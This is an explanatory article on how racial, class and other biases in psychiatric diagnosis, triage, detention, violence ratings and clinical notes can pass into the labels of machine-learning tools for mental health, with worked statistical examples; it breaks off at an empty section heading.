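# Inherited bias in psychiatry and in machine learning for digital mental health

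## What is bias in psychiatric assessment, and why does it matter to machine learning?

Bias in psychiatric assessment is systematic error in judging or measuring a patient's condition that depends on the patient's group, such as race, sex or social class. Psychiatry is more vulnerable to it than most of medicine because clinicians diagnose nearly all mental disorders from what patients say and do. Clinicians' conclusions go into medical records, which developers use to build digital mental health tools that screen for, monitor, triage or treat mental illness. These tools use machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. If the records are biased, a tool built on them can repeat that bias with every patient it assesses.

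### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

The criteria for psychiatric diagnosis come from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). For each disorder, they describe the symptoms and often specify how many a patient must have and for how long. For a major depressive episode, the DSM requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks, including low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The clinician asks about symptoms in an interview, watches how the patient speaks and behaves, and may talk to relatives or read earlier notes.

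The clinician then has to judge whether "tired most days" amounts to the loss of energy in the criteria, and whether a physical illness would explain it better. Chen, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Modern Views of Machine Learning for Precision Psychiatry*, point out that the clinician's observations, the behavioral symptoms and the patient's own report all vary a great deal. Sometimes the evidence is the way the patient speaks. *Introducing ELLIPS* (2024), a paper on the ethics of inferring psychiatric conditions from language, gives the example of schizophrenia, where clinicians infer disordered thought from speech that is sparse or drifts off the point. The clinician has to decide how much drift counts as a sign of disorder.

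Psychiatrists mostly cannot check a diagnosis with a biological test, the way a doctor can check for diabetes with a blood test. In Nautilus' *I’m Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), a former member of the committee planning the next DSM wrote that no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker (a biological sign that can be measured objectively), apart from certain proteins in Alzheimer's disease. One reason is that the diagnoses are syndromes, or overlapping clusters of symptoms. Depression and schizophrenia probably each contain several subgroups with different causes, so a single marker for either is unlikely.

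The association hopes to change this by adding biological factors and the patient's social and economic circumstances to the assessment in the next edition, according to *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). But the candidate biological markers lack validation for routine use, according to *APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis* (Becker's Behavioral Health). A task force on drug trials saw the lack of shared definitions, analytic standards and independent validation as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of promising signals (Kuntz, 2026, *ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials*). *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) criticizes the planners more sharply, for largely ignoring validity, that is, whether the manual's categories correspond to real illnesses.

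No laboratory test can yet settle a disagreement between two clinicians about a patient. Researchers who want a firmer reference standard use a structured interview, which has fixed questions and scoring rules. The interview removes some of the clinician's discretion, but it still depends on the patient's answers.

### A difference between groups can have several causes

Suppose a city's clinics record depression in 10 of every 100 adults in a poor district and 5 of every 100 in a rich one. Three different situations could produce these figures.

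- **A real difference in illness.** Depression is twice as common in the poor district, perhaps because of debt and insecure work.
- **A difference in access to care.** Ten in 100 adults are depressed in both districts, but half of those in the rich district see private therapists whose notes never reach the city's records.
- **An error of assessment.** Five in 100 are depressed in both districts, and clinicians in the poor one mistake the exhaustion of night-shift workers for depression in another five.

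The gap in the records is a disparity, meaning a difference between groups in diagnosis, treatment or outcome, whatever its cause. Only the mistake about the night-shift workers is assessment bias. The right prediction depends on the cause of the gap. If the poor district really has more illness, a model that predicts more depression there is right, and forcing it to make equal predictions across districts would hide people who need help. If the gap comes from clinicians' mistakes, the same predictions repeat those mistakes.

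The causes can also cancel out. If depression is twice as common in the poor district but its clinicians miss half the cases, the records show no gap. Something like this may be happening in the United States. Several studies found a lower lifetime risk of psychiatric disorders among Black Americans than among white Americans, but Fields, Black and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Governance for anti-racist AI in healthcare* that underdiagnosis or cultural differences may explain this finding better than a lower rate of illness.

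Even when rates of mental illness really do differ between groups, the cause of the difference can remain unclear. *Investigating the impact of poverty on mental illness in the UK Biobank* sets out two competing explanations for the higher rates among poorer people, neither of which involves mistaken diagnosis. Social causation holds that poverty makes people ill, while social selection holds that illness makes people poor.

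### Three episodes from the history

In a May 1851 report in *The New Orleans Medical and Surgical Journal*, the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright claimed to have discovered two diseases peculiar to Black people. The Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005) describes the journal as a reputable scholarly publication. The better known disease is "drapetomania", which supposedly caused enslaved people to run away. In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, Cartwright named running away as its diagnostic symptom and recommended whipping, in some cases, as prevention. The signs of the other disease were careless work and damaged property, and he thought that nearly all free Black people without a white person to direct them had it to some degree.

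AAIHS's *Slavery and Disability Discourse* describes how Cartwright turned a reasoned response to slavery into a pathology. *Running away from Drapetomania*, a paper for a historians' conference, argues that he had real standing in the South, partly because he used the newest methods of his day, pathological anatomy and medical statistics. His case is extreme, but it clearly shows a kind of error that careful interviewing cannot remove. Two planters would have agreed perfectly on who had run away, but the diagnosis would have been wrong every time because the bias was in the definition.

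A century later, the sociologist August Hollingshead and the psychiatrist Fredrick Redlich studied social class in New Haven, Connecticut. They divided the population into five classes by residence, occupation and education, and tried to count everyone in psychiatric treatment between late May and December 1950. They found 1,891 patients with usable data. Class V, the lowest, made up about 18% of the population and 38% of the patients. Their book, *Social Class and Mental Illness* (1958), became the standard reference for the claim that mental illness is more common in lower social classes.

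The figures do not quite support that claim. In a review from the time, *Social Class, Mental Illness, and American Psychiatry*, Miller and Mishler stressed that the study counted people in treatment, so it could not measure untreated illness. They also pointed to Hollingshead and Redlich's separate figures for new patients and those already in care when the count began. New cases of psychosis, the group of disorders that includes schizophrenia, came to 28 per 100,000 people in the top two classes and 73 in Class V. For patients already in continuous care, the figures were 117 and 1,344. The Class V rate was therefore less than three times the rate in the top two classes for new cases, but more than eleven times for long-term ones. Poorer patients with psychosis accumulated in care because they stayed there. Redlich said in 1957 that the concentration of schizophrenia in the lower classes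 came mostly from differences in treatment and chances of rehabilitation.

The evidence on treatment was stronger. Among patients with psychosis, the police and courts had referred 52% of those in Class V, while a third of those in Class I had come of their own accord. Among people with neuroses (roughly, anxiety, depression and related conditions) who saw private practitioners, 45% in the top two classes received psychoanalysis or similar therapy, while more than 85% in Classes IV and V received "directive" therapy. *Social class and psychiatric practice*, a later follow-up at the region's community mental health center, reported that more than half of the lower-class patients who came for evaluation left without being assigned to treatment.

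Assessment errors may have added to the gap. Miller and Mishler cited a 1956 dissertation in which William Haase showed that examiners judged the same symptoms as more severe when subtle cues suggested that the patient was working class. If New Haven's psychiatrists did the same, patients' class influenced the diagnoses that the study compared across classes. Miller and Mishler thought that one experiment was not enough to overturn the findings, but was enough reason to withhold final acceptance of them.

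On January 18, 2021, the American Psychiatric Association apologized for enabling racist practices in psychiatric treatment. *APA's Apology to Black, Indigenous and People of Color* (2021) named differences in schizophrenia diagnosis between white and other patients as a present-day example. Its *Historical Addendum to APA's Apology to Black, Indigenous and People of Color* (2021) recounts the segregated care of the association's early years and its silence on drapetomania. When Black members demanded action on inequities in 1969, the association responded with an award and a non-voting seat on its board. Danielle Hairston, president of the association's Black caucus, called its recent efforts "tiny, superficial, palatable steps" in an interview with Warner for *Psychiatry Confronts Its Racist Past, and Tries to Make Amends* (2021). The apology matters here because in it the publisher of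 the DSM acknowledges that the problem persists, though it does not estimate how large the problem is.

### What digital tools take in and predict

Some tools use records that a health service already holds, including diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and the free text of clinical notes. Chen and colleagues describe models that use the symptoms in such notes to predict bipolar disorder or suicidal thoughts. The model in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* uses routine health records to predict how women would score on screening questionnaires for mood and anxiety disorders around childbirth. It is meant to find women who would not answer sensitive questions openly, for instance with family in the room.

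Other tools measure behavior directly. Speech models detect features such as jitter, a slight unsteadiness in vocal pitch that increases with the severity of depression, and long pauses, which are more common in schizophrenia. Phones and wearables record location, movement, typing speed, calls and heart rate. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The role of technology in mental healthcare* reports that researchers have used such data to follow patients' response to treatment and try to prevent relapses. It also describes a Facebook algorithm for finding posts by people at risk of suicide or self-harm. The signals are ambiguous. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that a racing heart can result from stress or from running for a bus.

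Chatbots take conversation as their input. *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens* (Yesha, Orezzoli and colleagues, 2026) describes Wysa, an app that responds to the emotions users express and offers exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. The paper adds that millions of Americans with mental health conditions now turn to general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed for mental health support. Triage tools estimate how urgently a person needs care. AI scribes turn a recording of the appointment into a clinical note. They make no predictions about the patient, but the note may later help to train another model.

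### Features, labels and errors

Most of the predictive tools use supervised learning. Developers collect training data, which consists of past cases with both inputs and an answer. The inputs are called features, such as age, prescriptions or words in the notes. The model learns to predict the answer, called the label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test the model on cases it has not seen.

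The label is always something a person or an instrument recorded, not the illness itself. For the childbirth model it is a questionnaire score, and for many record-based models it is a clinician's diagnosis. Chen and colleagues report that most social media research has used people's own statements that they have a mental illness.

The table shows an invented model that gives each of 100 patients a risk of depression. Twenty of them have it.

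| Risk the model gives | Patients | With depression | Without depression |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 4% | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Suppose the clinic flags everyone with a risk of 60%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. If the clinic also flags the patients with a 20% risk, sensitivity rises to 18 of 20, or 90%, and the false positive rate to 32 of 80, or 40%. The model is the same, but the clinic has chosen to miss fewer people and accept more false alarms.

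Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of the 30 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 6 have depression, which is 20%. The other rows also match, so this model is well calibrated.

A model can perform well overall but poorly for one group. Suppose that 10 of the 20 patients with depression are Black and 10 are white, and that at the higher cutoff the model flags 3 of the Black patients and 9 of the white patients. Sensitivity is then 30% for Black patients and 90% for white patients, although it is still 60% overall. Researchers therefore calculate each measure separately for each group.

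All these calculations depend on the columns "with depression" and "without depression" being correct, but those columns come from labels, which can be wrong. When a model flags someone whose depression a clinician overlooked, that correct result counts as a false positive.

### How a model inherits bias that nobody intended

A model is trained to match its labels, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a sound diagnosis from a prejudiced one. If clinicians overlook depression in one group, the model that best matches their records will overlook it too. This can happen even if the developers hold no prejudice and the clinicians are unaware of their own. *Can Digital Tools Fix Bias in Mental Health Triage?* reports on a 2026 study of more than 74,000 visits to children's emergency departments. Staff were more likely to assign too low an urgency to children who were Black or Hispanic, or who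 preferred Spanish. The study's lead author, Jennifer Hoffmann, suggested unconscious bias, too little use of professional interpreters and wider problems in the health system as possible causes. A model trained on those urgency scores would learn the combined effects of all these causes.

Missing data can also introduce bias. Patients with little access to doctors leave thin records, which *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry* lists as a source of bias, along with errors in what patients remember or are willing to report. For language models, *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* draws on a classification of bias sources that also includes how developers represent text as input, the model itself, and research design choices such as which language to study.

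Deleting race from the features does not solve the problem, because other features can stand in for it. The best-known example comes from general medicine. Fields and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and others of a widely used algorithm for finding patients with complex health needs. At the same risk score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. The algorithm did not use race, but it predicted the cost of care as a proxy for need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

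*Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* presents automated assessment as a response to the subjectivity of interviews and questionnaires. There is a serious case for this approach, since a microphone or motion sensor records the same quantities whoever the patient is, and the recording may well be more consistent than a clinician's impression. But a model still needs labels to learn which voices or movements indicate depression, and these usually come from the same interviews and questionnaires.

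Once a tool is in use, its predictions can also shape the records used to train later models. If the tool flags a group too rarely, that group gets fewer follow-up interviews and therefore fewer diagnoses, and a later model learns from those records that the group is healthy. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) describes such a self-reinforcing cycle, and *A Call to Action on Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Artificial Intelligence* warns that it could affect who is diagnosed, who is treated and how well the treatment works.

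## At which stages of care do groups of patients fare differently?

Researchers have found differences between groups at every stage of psychiatric care, from the first request for help to the wording of clinical notes. They know more about the causes at some stages than at others. They can send therapists matching appointment requests and vary the caller's apparent race or class, but they can't randomly assign patients to arrive with the police. For the later stages, they mostly use real patients' records, and each stage changes what those records contain.

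Many of the studies report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who experience it divided by the number who do not. If 20 of 100 people in one group see a doctor and 10 of 100 in another, the odds are 20/80 and 10/90, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no difference. An adjusted odds ratio comes from a statistical model that compares people who are alike in other recorded respects, such as age.

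### Seeking help

Some people with symptoms never see a professional. A systematic review, *Barriers and facilitators of older adults for professional mental health help-seeking*, includes a 2011 US study with 1,606 participants. Compared with non-Hispanic white Americans, Filipino Americans had 2.25 times the adjusted odds of reporting symptoms of mental distress, and Korean Americans had 2.10 times the odds. Yet Filipino Americans had only 0.41 times the odds of having seen a medical provider and 0.20 times the odds of having taken prescription medication. For Korean Americans, the figures were 0.24 and 0.15. These estimates are uncertain. For Korean Americans seeing a provider, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 0.08 to 0.69.

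Groups also differ in their reasons for staying away from care. A US study of 93,938 people, included in the same review, found that racial and ethnic groups differed in how comfortable they felt discussing personal problems with a professional and in how much they worried that someone would find out. The odds of reporting a hard time getting an appointment were also 2.3 times as high for Hispanic respondents as for white respondents, so some people who seem reluctant to seek care may have tried and failed to get it.

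All of these people are missing from clinical datasets. A health service that has treated few Korean Americans for depression cannot tell from its own records whether the illness is rare in that group or whether few of those who have it sought treatment. Those who did may also be unusual, for instance because their illness was severe enough to overcome their doubts, and a model will learn what depression looks like in that group from them alone.

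### Getting an appointment

Researchers can test access to care with an audit study, in which they send fictitious but realistic requests to real providers and compare the replies. Kugelmass (2016), in *Sorry, I’m Not Accepting New Patients*, did this by voicemail with 320 psychotherapists in New York City. All worked alone, so no receptionist screened the calls, and all belonged to the same insurer's network. Actors recorded messages mentioning symptoms of depression or anxiety, naming that insurer's plan and asking for a weekday evening appointment. Names and speech patterns signaled race, while vocabulary and grammar were the main signals of class. Each therapist received two messages a month apart, one from a Black caller and one from a white caller of the same sex and class.

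| Caller | Calls | Appointment offers | Share of calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White, middle class | 160 | 45 | 28% |
| Black, middle class | 160 | 27 | 17% |
| White, working class | 160 | 13 | 8% |
| Black, working class | 160 | 12 | 8% |

Class made a larger difference than race, which mattered only among middle-class callers. The gap between the most and least favored callers was wider for evening slots, which callers had asked for. The white middle-class woman was offered an evening slot in one of every five calls, and the Black working-class man in one of every 80.

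The groups differed less in whether therapists called back than in whether they offered an appointment. Working-class callers' odds of getting any reply were 0.65 times those of middle-class callers, while their odds of getting an offer were 0.29 times as high. Kugelmass counted return messages that only asked the caller to ring again as no offer. These made up 31% of return messages, and some might have led to an offer after a conversation.

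Every caller had the same insurance, so the fee itself is unlikely to explain the gap, though therapists may have expected working-class patients to miss sessions or fail to pay their share of the cost. The class comparison is better controlled than the racial one because the same actor voiced the middle-class and working-class versions of each caller, while different actors voiced the Black and white callers. Kugelmass asked online listeners to rate the recordings and chose voices whose race and class they agreed on, but something particular to one voice could still account for part of the racial gap.

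Later audits by email found less difference by race alone. In *Gender Identity, Race, and Ethnicity-Based Discrimination in Access to Mental Health Care*, Fumarco, Harrell and colleagues (2020) emailed 1,000 providers across the United States, using names that signaled race and ethnicity but gave little hint of class. White patients received a positive reply 58.0% of the time, African American patients 55.5% and Hispanic patients 54.8%, differences small enough to be due to chance. A positive reply could be an offer of a phone call, a lower bar than the appointment Kugelmass required.

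Half of the emails also said that the writer was transgender or non-binary. Providers replied positively to 50.0% of African Americans who said this, compared with 61.5% of white patients who did not mention gender identity. After adjustment for state and timing, the gap was 13.3 percentage points. For African Americans who did not mention gender identity, the corresponding gap was only 2.4 points, which the experiment was too small to distinguish from zero.

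Kugelmass's email experiments with 908 providers, *Just the Type with whom I Like to Work* (2021), support the same conclusion. The first experiment showed no racial gap. In the second, the messages suggested that the writer had less education, and providers were less receptive overall. They were least receptive to Black help-seekers who had little education and a caseworker. Together, the audits are good evidence that therapists discriminate by class. The effect of race seems to depend on what else the therapist learns or infers about the help-seeker. Button registered a further audit in January 2026, *Gender Identity, Race, Ethnicity, and Health Insurance Discrimination*, which adds insurance to the characteristics studied.

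When a therapist doesn't return a prospective patient's voicemail, no medical record shows it. The caller may later appear in an insurer's data with a diagnosis of depression and no therapy sessions, just like a person who did not want therapy. A developer who assumes that patients without therapy sessions didn't need them will mistake the therapist's decision for the patient's.

### Triage in the emergency department

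In an emergency department, triage staff decide which patients need attention at once and which can wait. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) covers visits to 15 US emergency departments between 2021 and 2023 by children aged 5 to 17 with mental or behavioral symptoms. Staff there used the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

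To judge whether a score was right, the researchers looked at the child's first vital signs and pain score and at what happened next. Level 4, for example, is for a child who should need only one type of resource, such as laboratory tests or imaging. If staff used two or more types, or admitted the child, the visit counted as undertriaged, meaning the score was not urgent enough. A visit was overtriaged if the score was too urgent. Of 74,564 visits with complete data, 57.1% were overtriaged, 8.5% were undertriaged and 34.4% were scored appropriately.

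| Group | Undertriage, share of visits | Adjusted odds ratio for undertriage (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-Hispanic white | 8.5% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 8.3% | 1.28 (1.19–1.37) |
| Hispanic | 8.1% | 1.46 (1.31–1.63) |
| English preferred | 8.3% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Spanish preferred | 10.4% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |

The raw shares of undertriage barely differ by race, and white children have the highest. Black and Hispanic children have clearly higher odds than white children only after adjustment for the hospital, the year, the child's age, the mode of arrival and other features of the visit. The adjusted figures also leave out overtriage and compare undertriage only with appropriate triage, but this changes almost nothing. In the study's own counts, the unadjusted odds on that comparison for Black and Hispanic children are within 2% of those for white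 children.

Differences between hospitals could produce this pattern. Suppose Hospital A undertriages 6% of Black children and 4% of white children, and Hospital B undertriages 12% and 8%, so Black children fare worse at both. If 800 of 1,000 Black children go to A, 800 of 1,000 white children go to B, and the rest of each group go to the other hospital, the overall rate is 7.2% for both groups, because most of the Black children attend the more accurate hospital. The raw rate measures how often a group experiences the error, while the adjusted ratio comes closer to measuring whether staff treat similar children differently. The two agree for Spanish-speaking families, so the finding on language depends less on the choice of adjustment.

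Black children also had higher odds of overtriage (adjusted odds ratio 1.17). Because their scores were wrong more often in both directions, a developer could not correct them by moving every Black child up one level.

The standard of accuracy is also imperfect because it depends on how many tests staff order, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that bias may affect those decisions too. If a doctor orders extra tests because nobody can take a history in Spanish, the patient will appear undertriaged even if the original score was reasonable. Ordering too few tests hides a real case of undertriage. Under the index, staff should also assign level 2 to children who are a danger to themselves or others, but the dataset did not record that danger. Some suicidal children with normal vital signs were therefore counted as overtriaged, and since 83.5% of all visits received level 2, the overtriage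 figure of 57.1% is probably too high.

Triage leaves an urgency score, a waiting time and a set of test results in the record. A missing test can mean that the child did not need one or that nobody thought to order it. Hoffmann and colleagues excluded patients who left before a clinician saw them, and they warn that leaving early is one of the harms undertriage may cause.

### Treatment before a crisis

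Unequal treatment is hard to interpret without knowing how ill people are, because a group with milder symptoms should receive less treatment. Fumarco and colleagues cite research in which African Americans who reported an episode of depression were less likely than white Americans to receive treatment, even though their symptoms were more severe and more persistent.

*Disparities in Mental Health Care*, an annotated bibliography for psychiatry training programs, summarizes a 2021 study by Heun-Johnson and others of patients aged 10 to 21 who had a first episode of psychosis. White patients were more likely than Black or Hispanic patients to have received a behavioral health diagnosis and treatment before that episode. All the patients had private insurance, so a complete lack of coverage cannot explain the difference, although plans vary in what they pay for.

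Because of this gap, one 17-year-old may arrive at the hospital with two years of records showing anxiety diagnoses, therapy sessions and a prescription, while another with the same history of symptoms has an empty file. A model that predicts psychosis from earlier diagnoses and treatments could flag the first patient but would have no data to use for the second. Judging from the records alone, illness would also appear to come on more suddenly in Black and Hispanic teenagers.

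Access to mental health care can differ between minority groups. The bibliography also describes a survey of people aged 13 to 26 at HIV clinics. Among those who reported mental health symptoms, Black patients were less likely than others to have received mental health care or psychiatric medication, while Latino patients were more likely than non-Latino patients to have received care. All of them were already attending a clinic, so reaching the health system was not the obstacle. If a developer combined the two groups into a single "minority" category, these differences could cancel out.

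Treatment codes identify only patients who were treated, though developers may choose them as labels because they are plentiful and tidy. Before a patient is prescribed an antidepressant for depression, the patient has to reach a prescriber, the prescriber has to recognize the depression, and both have to agree to treat it. A developer who uses the prescription to identify depression therefore labels untreated patients as healthy.

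### Compulsory detention

Most countries allow clinicians to keep some people in a psychiatric hospital against their will. In England, the Mental Health Act permits this for the patient's own health or safety or to protect others. *Ethnic variations in compulsory detention under the Mental Health Act* (Barnett, Mackay and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of British and international studies in a meta-analysis. According to the Mental Elf's commentary on the paper, *Compulsory detention under the Mental Health Act*, people from Black and minority ethnic groups and migrants had a greater risk of detention than white or native-born people, and the risk varied between ethnic groups.

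In 2024-25, hospitals in England detained Black or Black British people at almost four times the rate of white people (262.4 against 65.8 per 100,000 population), according to NHS Providers' *Trusts tackling inequalities* (2025). NHS Digital's *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2025-26* reports 56,461 new detentions the following year, up 7.1%. The true number is probably higher because some providers sent incomplete data or none, and changes in data quality also affect the trend. Comparisons between ethnic groups are safer than comparisons over time, but NHS Digital's *Detentions* notes that they are valid only if the missing data do not introduce bias.

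Measured detention rates also depend on how staff record ethnicity. In the official figures for 2022-23, the rate was 63 per 100,000 for white British people, 158 for Black African people and 223 for Black Caribbean people, but 715 for people in the "other Black" category. That last rate probably reflects how hospitals record ethnicity more than it reflects a distinct population. If staff tick "other Black" for patients who described themselves as Black Caribbean in the census, the "other Black" rate comes out too high and the Black Caribbean rate too low. Anyone who checks a model's errors by ethnic group relies on the same hospital records.

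Even a perfectly recorded detention rate per 100,000 residents depends on how many people become severely ill, how many get help early enough to avoid a crisis, how many come to the attention of the police, and how readily clinicians detain the people they assess. Suppose severe illness were twice as common in one group as in another, and those who fell ill were twice as likely to go without early treatment. If only untreated people reached the point of detention, the first group's rate would be four times as high even if every assessor applied the same standard. The rate would also be four times as high if illness and early treatment were equal but assessors were four times as ready to detain people from that group. Assessment bias explains the difference only in the second case, though the first is still a serious inequality.

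Compulsion can continue after discharge. A community treatment order lets a patient live at home but allows clinicians to recall them to the hospital. NHS Providers reports that the gap in the use of these orders between Black people and others has widened. In *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25*, England's regulator, the Care Quality Commission, lists racial disparities in detention and community treatment orders among the problems behind the Mental Health Act reform that became law in December 2025.

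Detention adds a legal status code, an admission and usually many pages of observations by ward staff to a patient's file. A group that is missing from therapy records can therefore be overrepresented in hospital records. A developer who only counts patients may then conclude that the data represent that group well, even though the model would be trained mostly on records of people in crisis.

### Violence ratings and restraint

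Nurses on psychiatric wards often rate how likely each patient is to become violent. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) compared these ratings with recorded incidents at a large psychiatric hospital in Toronto, using 12,650 stays by 7,424 patients between 2016 and 2022. The nurses used a scale that covers impulsivity, irritability, unwillingness to follow directions and negative attitude to predict violence over the next 24 hours (Psychiatric News Alert, *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments*, 2024). Ratings matched what happened in 76% of cases, but most of those were patients with a low rating who did nothing violent, which is easier to predict. Ratings were much less accurate for Black patients, patients who came with the police and those in supported or unstable housing.

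The researchers focused mainly on false alarms, in which nurses rated a patient as high risk but the patient did not become violent. Before adjustment, false alarms were more common for men than for women, and for Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients than for white patients. When the researchers adjusted for all the variables together, these differences shrank or were no longer statistically significant. Patients who arrived with the police were still 2.14 times as likely to be the subject of a false alarm as patients who had admitted themselves. Diagnosis made a larger difference, with false alarms about three times as likely for patients with bipolar, neurodevelopmental or neurocognitive disorders as for those with depression or anxiety.

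Race may still make a difference despite the adjusted result. Suppose the police bring in 50 of 100 Black patients and 25 of 100 white patients, and nurses wrongly rate as dangerous 40% of those who come with the police and 20% of everyone else, whatever their race. That makes 30 false alarms among Black patients and 25 among white patients. An analysis that adjusts for police arrival finds no effect of race, because nurses treat Black and white patients who arrive the same way alike. Black patients still experience five more false alarms, because nurses use police arrival as a sign of danger. Dharma and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, naming police admission, housing and severe mental illness as the main drivers of the racial differences they saw.

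Some ratings counted as false alarms may also have been correct. Nurses rate risk so that staff can act on it, and staff may prevent an assault by calming a patient, moving them to a quieter room or giving them medication. The record of a prevented assault looks the same as the record of a patient who was never dangerous. If staff intervene more often with one group, that group's apparent rate of false alarms will rise for this reason too. The same uncertainty affects a model trained on such data to predict ward aggression, because the data don't show what would have happened if staff had not intervened.

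Restraint is the most forceful of these responses. Staff may hold or strap a patient down, or give a sedating drug. A study needs to record both the number of episodes and their length, because a yes-or-no code doesn't distinguish five minutes of restraint from five hours. Psychiatric News Alert refers readers to an article in *Psychiatric Services* on racial disparities in both measures among psychiatric inpatients.

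Some datasets hide restraint less obviously. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the Emergency Severity Index does not count physical restraint or one-to-one observation as resources, but their study did count drugs injected to restrain a child as emergency medication. Two children could therefore behave the same way and meet equally forceful responses, yet only the one who was injected would look like an urgent case in the data. If staff tend to hold children from some groups and sedate children from others, that difference in restraint would look like a difference in urgency.

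### The written record

Clinicians' notes contain their opinions of patients as well as facts. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 review of fairness in healthcare AI by Wang, Emami and colleagues, includes a study by Sun and others of records for 18,459 patients at an urban academic medical center. Sun's team used language-processing software to find negative descriptions of patients and regression models to test whether their use varied by race or ethnicity.

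Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, cite two studies of emergency departments in which Black patients were more likely than others to be described in negative or stigmatizing words. They extended this research to psychiatry, using the first psychiatric note from the emergency department for each of 29,005 patients at a large medical center. They asked Mistral, an open large language model, to imagine being the patient and label each sentence of the note negative, neutral or positive. Negative language in this research includes doubts about a patient's credibility or judgment and descriptions of the patient as noncompliant or threatening.

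On average, 28% of the sentences were negative for the 8,114 patients with a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis, compared with 22% for those with anxiety, bipolar, depressive or trauma-related disorders. When the researchers predicted the schizophrenia diagnosis from age, sex, race, neighborhood income and earlier diagnoses, Black patients had 1.10 times the odds of white patients. The difference was no longer significant after they added the share of negative sentences to the model. They interpret this share as a measure of exposure to clinician bias. If they are right, bias accounts for some of what otherwise looks like an effect of race.

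Their other results make this reading less convincing. The share of negative sentences hardly differed between racial groups. It averaged 24% for Black patients, and race and ethnicity accounted for only about 0.2% of its variation, so it is unlikely to explain much of a gap between the groups. The second model also let the effect of negative language differ by racial group, and such language raised the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis more for Black patients. Part of the racial difference may therefore have moved from one term of the model to another instead of going away.

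Severity is another possible explanation. Schizophrenia can involve frightening or disorganized behavior, and an accurate description of it may well sound negative. Valentine and colleagues reply that Mistral refused to label some of the most explicit sentences, about self-harm or assault, so the most severe symptoms may have been left out of the analysis. But fewer than 1% of all sentences went without a label at first, and about 60% of those were fragments or irrelevant text, so refusals could not have removed much of the severity from the notes. The diagnosis also comes from the same visit as the note, so a clinician who already suspected schizophrenia may have written the note differently.

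A less expected finding is that Black patients' notes were the shortest, averaging 27.1 sentences, compared with 30.1 for Asian patients, whose notes were the longest. Black patients' notes also had fewer negative sentences than those of most groups, but the share of negative sentences was higher because clinicians had written less of everything else. The cause could be a shorter interview, a language or trust barrier, or a clinician who had already made up their mind. In each case, a model that reads the notes has less information about these patients, and a slightly larger share of it is unfavorable.

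Two of the authors checked 30 sentences for each label. They agreed with 78% of Mistral's negative labels, and Mistral had found 70% of the sentences they considered negative. This is accurate enough for comparing averages over thousands of patients, but not for telling whether one clinician's note about one patient is biased.

### What records cannot show about cause

To know whether a clinician's judgment depended on race, a researcher would need to see how the same clinician judged the same symptoms in a patient of another race. An audit study comes close to this for appointments, but records don't allow the comparison because each covers one patient, one clinician and one decision. The clinician whose judgment is in question has usually also recorded how severe the symptoms were, so adjusting for severity can conceal the bias. If clinicians overestimate how ill Black patients are and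 detain them for that reason, detention will appear even-handed when researchers compare patients with the same recorded severity.

The earlier stages can also produce the opposite mistake. Suppose Black and white people in a city are equally ill, but Black people have more trouble getting an appointment and reach the hospital only when their symptoms are severe. The Black patients in the hospital's records will be sicker on average than the white patients. A clinician who assessed every patient correctly would still give Black patients more severe diagnoses and more restrictive treatment, and would be hard to distinguish from a prejudiced clinician in the records. Researchers can tell the two apart only with information outside the usual records, such as a second assessment by someone who does not know the patient's race, or an experiment that shows clinicians identical cases.

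## Are the same symptoms diagnosed differently in different patients?

Clinicians sometimes diagnose the same symptoms differently in different patients. The best-studied case is schizophrenia in the United States, which clinicians diagnose about twice as often in Black people as in white people. Researchers have argued for decades over whether clinicians mistake other illnesses for schizophrenia in Black patients or whether the illness is more common among Black people, perhaps because of adversity and racism, though both can be true.

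This mistake is easy to make because hallucinations and delusions, though typical of schizophrenia, can also occur in severe depression and the manic phase of bipolar disorder. The DSM separates these illnesses largely by timing. In a mood disorder (depression or bipolar disorder), psychotic symptoms occur only during episodes of depression or mania, while in schizophrenia they also occur outside such episodes and dominate the illness. Schizoaffective disorder is a diagnosis for patients who show something of both patterns. The clinician therefore has to work out when each symptom occurred and how long it lasted, often from a frightened patient's memory. If the clinician gets this wrong, a patient with bipolar disorder may go without lithium and spend years on antipsychotic drugs, which can cause weight gain, diabetes and movement disorders.

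### The size of the gap

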